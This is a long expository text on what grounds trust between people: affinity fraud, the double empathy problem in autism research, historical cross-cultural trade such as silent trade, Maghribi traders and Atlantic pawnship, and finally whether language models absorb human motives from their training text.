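### Affinity fraud

Swindlers can exploit this kind of trust through affinity fraud, which is investment fraud aimed at people with something in common, such as a religion, an ethnic background or a profession. *Affinity Fraud* (2013), a warning from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that the swindlers either belong to the group or pretend to. They often persuade respected leaders to recommend the investment, and many of these leaders become victims too. In one case described in Financial Advisor's *SEC Issues Investor Alert On Affinity Scams*, the SEC accused a self-described "social capitalist" of taking $11 million from investors in church congregations, most of them African-American.

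Many of these frauds are Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. An early investor who tells the congregation about her returns is honest and well known, and she really has received the money. But because it came from later investors, her recommendation is no evidence that the investment exists.

A group's own ways of punishing cheats can also fail. According to the SEC's *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023), victims often try to work things out within the group instead of going to the authorities, and regulators have more trouble detecting fraud in close-knit groups. The loyalty that usually deters members from cheating can therefore protect a member who has cheated.

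A shared background can even be a warning sign. Suppose that 1 percent of the people who offer a woman an investment are swindlers, and that 2 percent of the honest sellers belong to her church. If swindlers chose their targets at random, 2 percent of them would belong too, and membership would not affect the odds of fraud. But if half of the swindlers who approach her have joined her church or claim to belong, membership multiplies those odds by 25, and the chance that a seller from her church is a swindler rises to about 20 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters who made the approach. She can largely avoid the problem by looking for an adviser among people who joined the church long before they could have known about her savings.

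### When similarity is evidence

Similarity is evidence of trustworthiness when it makes good conduct more likely. For a shared group membership to do this, the other person should know about it, since otherwise they have no reason to treat a fellow member specially. The group should have a norm about the conduct in question, and other members should be likely to hear if someone breaks it. Membership should also be hard to fake, as when it takes years of attendance or other members can confirm it. A shared accent or a symbol on a business card meets almost none of these conditions.

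If these conditions don't hold, similarity mostly provides familiarity. This helps people predict someone who thinks as they do, because they can use their own reactions as a guide. The same may apply to a shared neurotype, such as when both people are autistic. But familiarity is little evidence of good motives. People who trade with other groups often have to find other grounds for trust.

A sitter from the parents' church has more to lose by neglecting the child, as long as the parents would tell others and the congregation would care. It also helps if she has belonged to the church for years and has worked for other families there whom the parents can ask about her.

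## Trusting across neurotypes: the double empathy problem

Suppose a babysitter looks at the carpet while she talks in an interview. The parents ask whether she would ring them if the child felt unwell, and she answers, "It depends how unwell." She means that she would ring about a fever but not about a sneeze. The parents think she is avoiding the question, because they would be if they looked away and answered like that. If she is autistic, her manner may be ordinary for her, and their simulation of her has failed without their noticing.

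Clinicians diagnose autism from lifelong difficulties with social communication, along with repetitive behaviour, narrow interests and unusual responses to sound, light and other sensations. Autistic and non-autistic people have different neurotypes, or broad styles of brain development and thinking. They can still share a language, a church and a home town, so someone who looks for those similarities may miss the difference in neurotype.

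### A difficulty on one side or both

Damian Milton, a British sociologist who is himself autistic, argued in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012) that the failure behind these misunderstandings is mutual. The best-known explanation is that autistic people have a weak "theory of mind", the ability to recognise that other people have thoughts, beliefs and feelings different from one's own. Milton pointed out that non-autistic people's guesses about what autistic people think and feel are often very inaccurate too. He called this mutual failure the double empathy problem, because both people experience it and neither causes it alone.

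In Milton's account, misunderstanding is an everyday and often traumatic experience for autistic people, whereas non-autistic people encounter it rarely and can explain it away by deciding that the other person is abnormal. Autistic people also have to learn how the majority thinks to get by, so Milton suspects that many of them understand non-autistic people better than non-autistic people understand them.

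The two views make different predictions about who will understand whom. A third possibility is that autistic people's expressions are harder for everyone to read. The table uses invented success rates to show what we would see if each explanation were the only true one.

| Who is reading whom | Autistic people read others less well | Autistic people are harder to read | The two neurotypes are mismatched |
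|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic reading non-autistic | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Non-autistic reading autistic | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Autistic reading non-autistic | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Autistic reading autistic | 50% | 50% | 70% |

If non-autistic people misread autistic people, that counts against the first explanation being complete, but it fits both of the others. To tell those two apart, researchers have to study how well autistic people understand each other.

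### Passing a story down a chain

Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, used a version of the game of Telephone to compare how well information passes within and between the two groups. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight people. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and in the other three autistic and non-autistic people alternated. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story about a bear's surreal adventure, which contained 30 details. That person told it to the second, who told it to the third, and so on. People passed on an average of 13.0 details in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed ones.

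This is roughly what Milton's theory predicts, but the poor result in the mixed chains is hard to interpret. Much of the difference was there from the beginning, although Crompton and colleagues describe a steeper decline in these chains. The lines they fitted to the scores are about 5.5 details apart at the first retelling and 1.5 apart by the eighth. The first speaker in every mixed chain was non-autistic and had heard the story from the researcher. These three speakers may have simplified it for an autistic listener, as the researchers suggest, or they may just have remembered less of it. They can't account for the whole difference, because the mixed chains also kept a smaller share of what their own first speaker had passed on (52 percent on average, compared with 59 and 64 percent in the other two groups). But the analysis treated the 72 people as independent. Nobody can pass on a detail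 that an earlier person has dropped, so the experiment in effect compared nine chains.

The team then ran a much larger experiment, and a journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas formed chains of up to six and passed on both a fictional story and a factual passage. This time the analysis allowed for the links between people in the same chain. The mixed chains did no worse than the others. For the fictional story, the results were about 8 times as probable under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it (a Bayes factor of 7.91). For the factual passage, they were 125 times as probable.

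Crompton and colleagues offer several explanations for the change. Their new participants were more varied, so differences in age, gender or background may have mattered more than neurotype. Younger autistic people may also be more inclined to mask, or hide their autistic traits to fit in. Retelling a story is also easier than a real conversation, where people interrupt and change the subject. Any of these explanations could be right, but the researchers had expected the original result to hold. It is at least as likely that the original result came from having so few chains.

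In a visual version of the task, reported in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025), 310 people showed one another how to twist a 24-section puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. Here too, autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains reproduced the shape about equally well. But the autistic participants were almost certainly the same people in both studies, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first. The two autistic groups had the same size, average age and mix of genders, and the researchers recruited them in the same three cities at the same time.

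Nobody in these experiments had to work out what a partner was thinking or feeling, so someone who believes in an autistic deficit in theory of mind can reply that the tasks didn't test it. But the experiments suggest that people can pass on explicit information across neurotypes about as well as within them. So instead of trying to interpret "It depends how unwell," the parents can ask the sitter what would make her ring and agree on a temperature.

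### Reading movements, feelings and thoughts

Other researchers have tested mind-reading more directly. In a standard test, people watch two triangles move around a screen and say what the triangles are doing to each other, such as coaxing or mocking. Autistic people tend to do worse, but non-autistic researchers had made the animations. Edey and colleagues (2016) asked both autistic and non-autistic people to make animations and then interpret each other's. Non-autistic people were worse at interpreting autistic people's animations than those by other non-autistic people. Autistic people did about as well with both kinds.

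Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, ran a similar experiment with 49 people in Britain and 48 in Japan. They found the same pattern in Britain, again with no advantage for autistic people interpreting each other's animations. In Japan, it made no difference who had made the animation or who was watching. The researchers suggest that Japanese people may express their inner states less through movement, so the test may not suit them. The groups were also so small that the study could have missed a moderate difference. In Britain, the effect appeared for plain actions such as following and dancing as well as for teasing and arguing, so it may depend more on how people interpret movement than on how they infer mental states.

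The British results may help explain why autistic people had no advantage with each other. British participants interpreted an animation more accurately if its movements resembled their own, and the autistic participants' movements varied more from person to person. An autistic person may therefore move differently from most other autistic people, as well as from non-autistic people. *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study that found a similar pattern in likes and dislikes. Autistic and non-autistic people learned about others' preferences in much the same way, but autistic people's preferences were more varied and harder to predict. If autistic people vary more, simulation should work less well between two of them than between two non-autistic people.

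Studies of empathic accuracy use real people instead of triangles. Someone talks on film and later reports what they were feeling or thinking at the time, and viewers try to guess it. In *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024), 81 members of the public rated the changing strength of speakers' emotions. They followed the autistic speakers fairly well, but less well than the others when the stories were happy or sad. For happy stories, the average correlation between a viewer's ratings and the speaker's own was 0.78 for autistic speakers and 0.87 for non-autistic speakers. For sad stories, the figures were 0.86 and 0.91. There was no significant difference for anger or fear. However, the film showed only two autistic speakers, who may have been unusually hard to read, and the study had no group of autistic viewers for comparison.

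Two later studies included autistic viewers. In *Mutual (Mis)Understanding*, 106 adults, 55 of them autistic, watched conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person and guessed what each was thinking. Autistic viewers were no better at guessing the thoughts of autistic people. They were less accurate in general than non-autistic viewers, as the older view predicts. *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, a larger study with 235 viewers and ten storytellers, found no significant difference in accuracy between autistic and non-autistic viewers, or between autistic and non-autistic storytellers. Autistic viewers did slightly better with autistic storytellers than non-autistic viewers did, but the effect was tiny (*d* = 0.13) and just short of significance. Non-autistic viewers still reported feeling considerably more empathy than autistic viewers did (*d*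 = 0.67), so some autistic people may underestimate how well they understand others.

Milton's claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people has reasonable support, though not in every study or country. The claim that autistic people understand each other especially well has very little support, at least from experiments that measure accuracy.

### The argument over the theory

Some critics think the theory is too vague for any of these results to show much about whether it is true. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that researchers have never defined the theory clearly and confuse it with many other ideas, so it is hard to say what evidence would support or refute it. They advise against using it in clinics and other applied settings until this improves. In an article on Neuroscience News, the same team complains that many researchers say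 they are studying double empathy but don't measure empathy. The chain experiments are an example, since they measured how many details people passed on and how well people felt they got along.

Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the critics apply a double standard. A review by Bollen found 31 different conceptions of empathy in autism research, so the idea of an autistic empathy deficit is no clearer than the double empathy hypothesis. Many tests also assume that people show empathy the way non-autistic people do, for example by making eye contact, so an autistic person who cares but looks away will seem to lack empathy. Bollen and van Grunsven add that autistic people's own accounts are also evidence, and often describe easy, natural exchanges with other autistic people.

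This is a fair reply as far as the older theory is concerned, but it doesn't make Milton's any better supported. Bollen and van Grunsven explain the disappointing results for autistic pairs by noting that autistic people grow up surrounded by non-autistic norms, learn to mask, and get few chances to practise reading each other. *All the workplace is a stage* similarly argues that pressure to meet those norms can cause misunderstandings even between two neurodivergent colleagues. That may well be true, but if success between autistic people supports the theory and failure doesn't count against it, the theory predicts nothing about autistic pairs. One testable version would predict that autistic people with many autistic friends read other autistic people better than those with few. Calderoli (2026), in *A Distinct Communication Strategies Model of the Double Empathy Problem*, instead states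 the theory as a mathematical model and suggests experiments to measure its parameters.

In their reply, Bollen and van Grunsven also make an ethical argument. People treat empathy as a virtue and even as part of being human, so telling autistic people that they lack it can harm them. If the two theories were equally well supported, Bollen and van Grunsven would choose the less dehumanising one. That is a good reason to be careful about how we describe people, but it isn't evidence about whether two autistic people will understand each other.

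The older theory, that autistic people are "mind blind", is also disputed. In Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026), Travis LaCroix argues that the evidence for it has always been weak and inconsistent. A commentary on his work, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, responds that he ignores a "staggering number" of meta-analyses, which show that autistic people have more difficulty with theory of mind on average.

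These positions conflict less than they seem to. Many autistic people may read others well even if the average is lower, and a lower average doesn't justify calling anyone mind-blind. A meta-analysis also can't correct a bias that its studies share. If most of them used non-autistic people's faces, stories or animations, combining them gives a more precise estimate of how well autistic people read non-autistic people. *Mutual (Mis)Understanding* is better evidence for the commentary's view, because autistic viewers were less accurate in a test that included autistic people's thoughts.

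### First impressions and liking

For someone deciding whether to trust a stranger, first impressions may matter more than any of these accuracy scores. *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person* (Rum, Genzer and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which non-autistic people met autistic people briefly or watched short videos of them. The participants judged the autistic people less likeable, more awkward and less credible than non-autistic people, and were less interested in getting to know them. According to *The Joy and the Pain of Being Alone*, such impressions can lead to exclusion and bullying. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students watched pairs of people getting to know each other, and tended to rate the non-autistic people and their conversations most favourably.

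In the large chain experiment too, people's feelings about their partners differed between types of chain, although their accuracy did not. Participants rated how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward each exchange had been, for a total of up to 500 points. When telling the story, people in non-autistic chains gave ratings about 36 points higher than people in mixed chains and 33 points higher than people in autistic chains. The differences were smaller when they were listening. So people can understand each other equally well and still come away with a poorer impression. Since the autistic chains scored about as low as the mixed ones, a mismatch in neurotype doesn't explain this result well.

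Other studies have found that autistic people get on better with each other. Simply Psychology's *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* describes an experiment in which autistic adults felt more rapport in autistic groups than in mixed ones, while non-autistic adults felt about the same in both. According to the review *Communication in Autistic Adults*, non-autistic pairs feel more rapport when they look at each other and make small sounds of agreement, whereas autistic pairs feel more when they do less of this. A non-autistic parent may therefore mistake an autistic sitter's silence for a lack of interest when she is listening carefully. Autistic people also tend to speak more directly, which other autistic people often welcome and non-autistic people may find rude.

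People can feel comfortable with someone without reading them accurately. An autistic person may relax with another autistic person because there is no need to mask, and so trust them more readily, without being any better at telling whether they will keep a promise. Non-autistic people can make the same mistake with a charming non-autistic stranger, but they are less likely to notice it because most people they meet share their neurotype.

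### Telling people about the diagnosis

If non-autistic people misjudge autistic people because they wrongly assume that autistic people are like them, telling them that someone is autistic should help. Rum and colleagues tested this with a short video of a 35-year-old autistic man talking about a relationship that had ended. The video had two versions of the introduction, and he mentioned that he was autistic in only one of them. In the first of three experiments, 99 non-autistic students each watched one version. Those who knew about the diagnosis were better at judging how strongly he had felt each of 12 emotions (*d* = 0.47) and more interested in meeting him (*d* = 0.65). They were not significantly better at following his feelings from moment to moment.

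The next two experiments, with 96 science and engineering students and 76 adults who were not students, gave less consistent results. Viewers in both were more willing to work with the man if they knew he was autistic, but the science and engineering students were no more interested in him socially. All three experiments used the same man and the same sad story, so we can't tell whether disclosure would help someone less sympathetic. Viewers also didn't have to act on their answers.

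In the large chain experiment, the researchers told about two thirds of the participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. Telling them made no detectable difference to how much information they passed on. Listeners who hadn't been told rated their rapport about 20 points out of 500 lower than those who had, and the difference for speakers was similar but just short of statistical significance. These averages include the chains with no autistic members, so they don't show the effect of learning that a partner is autistic.

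Disclosure probably works by giving people another explanation for behaviour they would otherwise hold against someone. Parents who know that the sitter is autistic have less reason to think she is being dishonest when she looks at the carpet. But if they know only a stereotype of autism, they may make a different wrong assumption. Autistic people report that disclosure can bring both understanding and discrimination, and many decide against it. A sitter can get some of the benefit without naming a diagnosis, for instance by saying, "I listen better when I'm not looking at people."

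### Unusual signals and ordinary motives

The double empathy problem is about how well people predict one another and read one another's signals. It gives no reason to think that autistic people lack the motives that keep people honest. Cheang and colleagues note that previous studies have had mixed results on whether autistic people respond to other people's emotions less strongly than non-autistic people, about as strongly, or more strongly. Studies have found more consistently that autistic people have trouble working out what others think or feel, although critics have found many flaws in those studies too.

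That difficulty differs from an absence of guilt. An autistic person may miss that a friend is upset, then feel terrible on finding out, while a person with psychopathic traits may know and not mind. An observer who sees only that neither comforted the friend could easily confuse the two. The autistic person needs someone to say plainly that the friend is upset, which would do little for a person who already knew and didn't care.

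None of the experiments on double empathy measured guilt or tested whether autistic people keep promises or return money entrusted to them, so they can't show whether autistic people are more or less trustworthy than others. They do show that non-autistic people's impressions are a poor basis for judging this. Timothy Levine's warning about honest autistic witnesses also applies to interviewing a sitter, whose references are a better guide.

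## Trading with people who share little of one's culture

A merchant landing on a distant coast might share no language, religion or law with the people there, and might never meet them again. Long-distance trade is therefore a good test of how little people need to understand each other to trade.

### Silent trade

The oldest account of such trade suggests that it needs almost no shared culture. Herodotus, in his *Histories*, repeats a story that Carthaginians told about a people on the African coast beyond the Strait of Gibraltar. The Carthaginians laid their goods along the beach, went back to their ships and lit a smoky fire. The local people came down, put some gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the Carthaginians thought the gold was enough, they took it and sailed away. If not, they waited on board until the local people added more. Neither side touched what the other had left until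 both were satisfied.

Harrison (2022), in *History as Contagion?*, points out how easily the trade Herodotus describes between the Carthaginians and local people could have gone wrong. The Carthaginians could have kept waiting until the pile of gold was absurdly large, and the local people could have walked off with their gold. In many similar stories, fear of a god keeps people honest, but Herodotus mentions no such fear. In a later account from Timor, merchants landed only small quantities at a time, which limited what anyone could lose.

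Silent trade may never have happened as Herodotus describes. The historian Farias, in *Silent Trade* (1974), examined a thousand years of such reports from West Africa and found that many depended on middlemen between the gold producers and foreign buyers, who had an obvious reason to make direct contact sound impossible. In the fourteenth century, the Arab writer al-Umari recorded information from the ruler of Mali and from a man said to have lived in its capital for 35 years, and neither mentioned silent trade. A position paper from the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2020) treats the story as a fiction that persists despite being debunked and that makes Africa seem cut off from the rest of history.

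Harrison is less dismissive. Small groups of hunter-gatherers had good reasons to avoid strangers, and some exchanges may well have happened without conversation. The anthropologist James Woodburn suggests that people sometimes happened not to speak when they traded, and storytellers turned this into a rule against speaking. Someone could similarly see that a household never meets its milkman and wrongly conclude that they are forbidden to meet.

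Even if the story is true, the two sides had something in common. Farias notes that it presupposes a "shared table of market and moral values". Both peoples had to see gold beside a pile of goods as an offer, and to accept that unguarded goods still belonged to someone.

### Brokers and diasporas

Real traders more often paid someone who understood both sides. Farias mentions the *mai gida*, a West African landlord who also acted as a broker. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Abner Cohen studied such landlords among Hausa people from northern Nigeria who had settled in the Yoruba city of Ibadan. A Hausa dealer who brought cattle south stayed with a Hausa landlord. The landlord found Yoruba butchers to buy the cattle on credit, and had to pay the dealer himself if a butcher defaulted. So the dealer needed to trust only the landlord, who shared his language and religion and knew the butchers.

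The historian Philip Curtin found similar settlements in many periods and called them trade diasporas. Merchants moved to a foreign town, learned its ways and acted as go-betweens for people from home. Calafat (2011), in *Familles, réseaux et confiance*, credits Curtin with the term "cross-cultural trade" for the business they made possible.

Even with a broker, somebody still has to understand both cultures. The broker can also exploit either side, because neither can check what the other said. Traders who settle among another people are vulnerable to their hosts. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, lists the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe among the trading minorities that have repeatedly suffered violence.

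### What future trade must be worth

A merchant who sends goods abroad has to leave them with an agent, who may steal them or lie about the price they fetched. Suppose an agent receives goods worth 1,000 dinars each year and earns a commission of 120 for selling them. If he lost this work, he could earn 20 a year in another job. The trade has a 90 percent chance of continuing each year, so he can expect 9 more years of it on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1).

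He gains 1,000 − 120 = 880 dinars now by keeping the goods. If no merchant ever hires him again, he loses 100 dinars a year for an expected 9 years, or 900 dinars, so honesty leaves him only 20 dinars better off. If the other merchants don't hear about the theft and he finds a new employer after two years, he loses only 90 + 81 = 171 dinars, and a selfish agent would steal.

A merchant can compensate by paying his agent more. The table shows the lowest commission that would keep a selfish agent honest. The last column assumes that an agent who cheated would be honest with his new employer. If he meant to cheat again, the commission would have to be even higher.

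| Chance that trade continues each year | Expected further years | Commission needed if everyone shuns cheats | Commission needed if a cheat is rehired after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 510 | 580 |
| 80% | 4 | 216 | 422 |
| 90% | 9 | 118 | 382 |
| 95% | 19 | 69 | 364 |

When trade is secure, the threat of being shunned greatly reduces what a merchant must pay to keep an agent honest. The threat helps little when war or piracy may close the route next year. The agent has to want money and care about the future, but he doesn't need to share the merchant's culture.

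### Did the Maghribi traders shun cheats?

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean. In *The Maghribi traders* (2012), the economist Avner Greif argues that they deterred cheating through a coalition in which an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose the business of the others. He contrasts them with the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who depended more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with an agent.

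The evidence comes from old papers left in a synagogue near Cairo because they might contain the name of God. Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. In one letter, he complained to a former business associate that the man was now ashamed to receive his letters. In another, he wrote that nobody in Jerusalem would go into partnership with him.

Edwards and Ogilvie reject Greif's account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped informally. In Abun's case, they thought the accusation was made in a court of law and that informal pressure only supplemented formal pressure. Greif replies that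 the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather, and that a translator misled Edwards and Ogilvie by writing "court".

Greif also says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. By his count, the scholarship that Edwards and Ogilvie cite contains only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. But Edwards and Ogilvie object that the surviving papers can't show how often traders went to court. Of the 818 documents about known traders in a standard collection, most are letters and only 26 are court records. If people were more likely to leave letters than legal papers in the synagogue, a count of surviving disputes could understate how often traders went to court.

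Abun's letters are good evidence that gossip could ruin a trader, but weaker evidence that the whole group would have acted together or that gossip did most of what courts did elsewhere. They also show a weakness of shunning, which is that gossip can punish someone who turns out to be innocent. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abun eventually cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network.

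The Maghribis shared a religion, a region of origin and often acquaintances, so their case doesn't show that people can trust strangers. Their arrangement let them trade over great distances while relying mostly on one another. But the case does illustrate how emotions can help motivate people other than the victim to punish a cheat. The man who was ashamed to receive Abun's letters was embarrassed to be associated with a suspected cheat.

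### People held as pledges

Traders in the Atlantic slave trade used a much harsher arrangement. At Old Calabar, in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, British captains advanced goods on credit to local merchants, who used them to buy captives inland. As security, a merchant left people with the captain, often his own relatives. If the merchant failed to deliver, the captain could sail away and sell these people into slavery. Lovejoy and Richardson (1999), in *Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History*, describe the Calabar trade's institutions as adjusting repeatedly to changing economic and political conditions.

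Historians call this practice pawnship. Lovejoy and Richardson (2001), in *The Business of Slaving*, found that European merchants relied on it in many but not all parts of western Africa between 1600 and 1810. It was also used in local finance. According to *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions* (2009), most credit in precolonial West Africa was given within networks of trust or secured by human pawns.

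A pledge works best if it is worth far more to the person who gives it than to the person who holds it. A father would pay a great deal to get his son back, while the captain could get only the price of a slave. The captain did better by waiting for payment as long as the debt was larger than that price, but if it was smaller, he had a reason to leave early with the pledge. The people of Calabar therefore needed some power over captains too. The Ekpe society, an association of leading men, held some of this power because it could hold up a ship whose captain had seized pawns.

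The captain had to know that the merchant loved his son, which he could guess from his own feelings or from having watched other families. He didn't have to understand the merchant's religion or politics. A merchant who cared nothing for the relatives he pledged could have abandoned them and kept the goods, unless losing them would have hurt his alliances or standing. Custom still affected which relative to ask for. In societies that trace descent through the mother, a man's heir may be his sister's son, so a foreigner who asked for the man's own son might have chosen the weaker pledge.

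None of this made anyone in the trade trustworthy more widely. The captains and merchants found ways to rely on each other, but both treated the captives, and sometimes the pledges, as goods. They could recognise a father's love, but this did not stop them from trading in other fathers and sons.

### Merchants of Livorno

In the early eighteenth century, Ergas and Silvera, a firm of Sephardic Jews (descendants of Jews from Spain and Portugal), traded from the Italian port of Livorno. The historian Francesca Trivellato reconstructed its business in *The Familiarity of Strangers* (2009), using a large collection of letters from 1704 to 1746. According to the Primo Levi Center's review of the book, the firm worked with Italian Christians in Lisbon and Hindu merchants in Goa, but used marriage and kinship to support its trade with Aleppo.

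The partners could not assume that fellow Sephardim were honest. According to the review, trust within the group had to be built and maintained, as it did with outsiders. Trade with people of other faiths depended on familiarity, which came partly from years of letters and grew with further trade. Yet Trivellato found that this familiarity could exist alongside religious prejudice, so a Christian merchant could rely on a Jewish firm's accounts and still think badly of Jews.

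Knowing a partner's habits doesn't protect anyone against a bad investment. Samuel, in *Book Notes*, reports that the firm's correspondence ended in 1746 after a badly judged attempt to sell a 66-carat rough diamond. A single stone that large didn't suit a system that depended on many modest, repeated transactions.

### How much trust adds to trade

These cases show that people can trade across cultures, but not how much trade they lose through mistrust. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales estimated this loss for European countries in *Cultural Biases in Economic Exchange?* (2008; journal version 2009). They used surveys that asked people how much they trusted the citizens of various countries, from 1 (no trust at all) to 4 (a lot). Average answers ranged from 2.13, for Portuguese trust in Austrians, to 3.69, for Finnish trust in other Finns.

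Some nations trust more than others, and some seem more trustworthy to everybody. Together, these two tendencies explained 64 percent of the variation in trust between countries. Guiso and colleagues looked to the relationship between each pair of countries to explain the rest. People trusted a nation more if they shared its religion or resembled its people in traits such as height and hair colour, and less if the two countries had often been at war. France and England had fought each other for 198 years, compared with an average of 19 for all pairs, and this history predicted trust 0.7 standard deviations below average.

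A country exported about 10 percent more to another if the importing country's trust in it was one standard deviation higher. At that rate, distrust from two centuries of wars between France and England would reduce their trade by about 7 percent, a real but surprisingly small loss.

Trade could also create trust. Guiso and colleagues tried to deal with this by using only the part of trust predicted by shared religion and ancestry, which trade is unlikely to have caused. The estimated effect of trust on trade became much larger. They took this as a sign that culture also affects trade in other ways, so the larger estimate doesn't isolate the effect of trust. All the countries studied had working courts, and mistrust may harm trade more without them.

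Jha asked whether trade can produce peace between groups that remain different. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had an advantage in Indian Ocean trade because pilgrimage to Mecca connected its markets. Hindus in Indian ports therefore gained from having Muslim neighbours. Between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had taken over much of this trade, these old ports were one-fifth as prone to Hindu-Muslim riots as other towns. From 1950 to 1995, they were still about half as prone.

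Jha argues that this happened because each group offered something that the other could neither copy nor seize. A strong local trader can gain by driving out a foreigner who sells the same goods, but he loses a supplier if the foreigner sells different ones. Easy entry into overseas trade also helped, because competition between Muslim traders spread the gains to their customers. Inland towns with a history of skilled crafts, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons, later had more violence.

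Jha found a similar reduction in riots in places that became ports because the medieval coastline happened to provide a natural harbour, which makes it less likely that merchants had just chosen the most tolerant towns. Ports that had since silted up were also more peaceful, so modern shipping can't explain the result. Towns that became overseas ports only in modern times had no such reduction. Riots don't measure trust directly, but a 2005 survey also found more trust in districts whose main town was a medieval port. The old ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than comparable towns, so neither wealth nor religious similarity accounts for the peace.

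### Games in fifteen societies

If trade shapes how people treat strangers, people who depend on markets should treat them differently from people who grow or hunt their own food. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) tested this with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to wage earners in Missouri. Participants played up to three games, including the dictator game, in which they divided a day's local wage with an anonymous person from their community.

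The researchers measured a community's involvement in markets by the share of calories its households bought, which ranged from none among the Hadza to all in Missouri and Accra, the capital of Ghana. People in communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their food gave about 3.4 points more in the dictator game. Across the 15 populations, market involvement accounted for 52 percent of the variation in average offers. People who practised Christianity or Islam also gave more, but few participants practised neither, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent.

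The Au of Papua New Guinea were an exception. They bought only 1 percent of their food but made relatively high offers, as they had in an earlier study. Henrich and colleagues deliberately added a second group from New Guinea, the Sursurunga, and found the same pattern. People can therefore become generous towards an anonymous partner without much market experience.

People in larger communities were also more willing to punish stingy offers at their own expense. Henrich and colleagues suggest that gossip works less well as a community grows, so its members have to rely more on such punishment. They conclude that fairness towards strangers depends partly on norms that developed as societies grew, not just on inborn psychology. They also warn that experiments in industrial countries may reflect market norms more than human nature.

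The study can't show that markets made people fairer, since fairer communities may have found it easier to take up trade. Its results are also consistent with a willingness to share that is common to all the communities. Even in the population that gave least, people gave away an average of 26 percent of a day's wage when they could have kept everything. Some of this giving may reflect doubts about whether the choice was really anonymous, but it would be odd if none of it came from a willingness to share.

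### Culture and basic motives

The case for mechanisms is strong. Jews in Livorno did business with Hindus in Goa, and British captains gave credit to merchants whose beliefs they barely understood. Prejudice and old wars reduced trade without stopping it. The historical record favors successful trade, because traders who met once, robbed each other and never returned left few letters. But the surviving cases are enough to show that people can trade with very little shared culture, even without common customs, a common religion or mutual respect.

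The mechanisms that let people trade across cultures often depend on shared human motives, even when they seem to replace them. The threat of exclusion works only on someone who wants something the group supplies, such as goods or company. The promise of future trade matters only to someone who cares about next year, and a person given as a pledge provides little security if the trader doesn't love them. Merchants could assume these motives almost anywhere, even when they couldn't assume that a foreigner shared their views on interest or oaths.

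"Shared" may be slightly too strong a word, however. Trade depends on people wanting different things, or nobody would exchange gold for cloth. And a captain who had no affection for his own children could still have held a merchant's son as security, provided he knew how much the son mattered to his father. Each side needs only to know what the other values and to have some influence over it. Common motives make this easier to learn, because a newcomer can guess from his own motives and often be right. Without them, he would have to learn everything by watching, and might lose several cargoes before he understood what his partner wanted.

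People can also trade without having every ordinary motive. The low-anxiety psychopathic prisoners described earlier made fair offers to partners who could refuse them, apparently without much help from conscience. Guilt matters more when neither side can check what it is getting. A buyer can weigh gold on the beach but may not discover for months that a machine was badly made. Guiso and colleagues found that trust affected trade more for goods whose quality varies a lot, which are the hardest to cover fully in a contract.

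## Checking whether language models have acquired human motives and emotions

A captain at Old Calabar could assume that a merchant loved his son, because nearly all parents love their children. A language model has no children, but it has learned from a great many descriptions of parents. This training could have given it something like human motives, or only the ability to describe them. Researchers have looked for evidence both inside the models and in their behavior.

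### What human text could pass on

Much of the text in a model's pretraining data is about why people do things. Suppose a story breaks off just after a babysitter has lied about bedtime. A model will predict the next paragraph better if it represents what she did, why it was wrong and how people behave when they feel guilty. Pretraining can therefore give a model human concepts, knowledge of norms and typical patterns of emotional reaction. A model can also write the kinds of text it can predict, so if it has learned when people apologise, it can write an apology itself.

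Training on text can't give a model a body that gets tired, a family, or ancestors who did better if they kept their friends. If guilt depends on these, a model may learn when people feel guilt without feeling it itself. Still, if decent characters in books usually resist temptation, a model that has learned to continue their stories may also resist it when working as an assistant.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a persona selection account. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, summarise it as the view that later training selects among the characters, or personas, that a model learned in pretraining. An honest assistant would then get its honesty from honest people in the pretraining text. But that text also includes many swindlers, so a lot would depend on which persona the later training selected.

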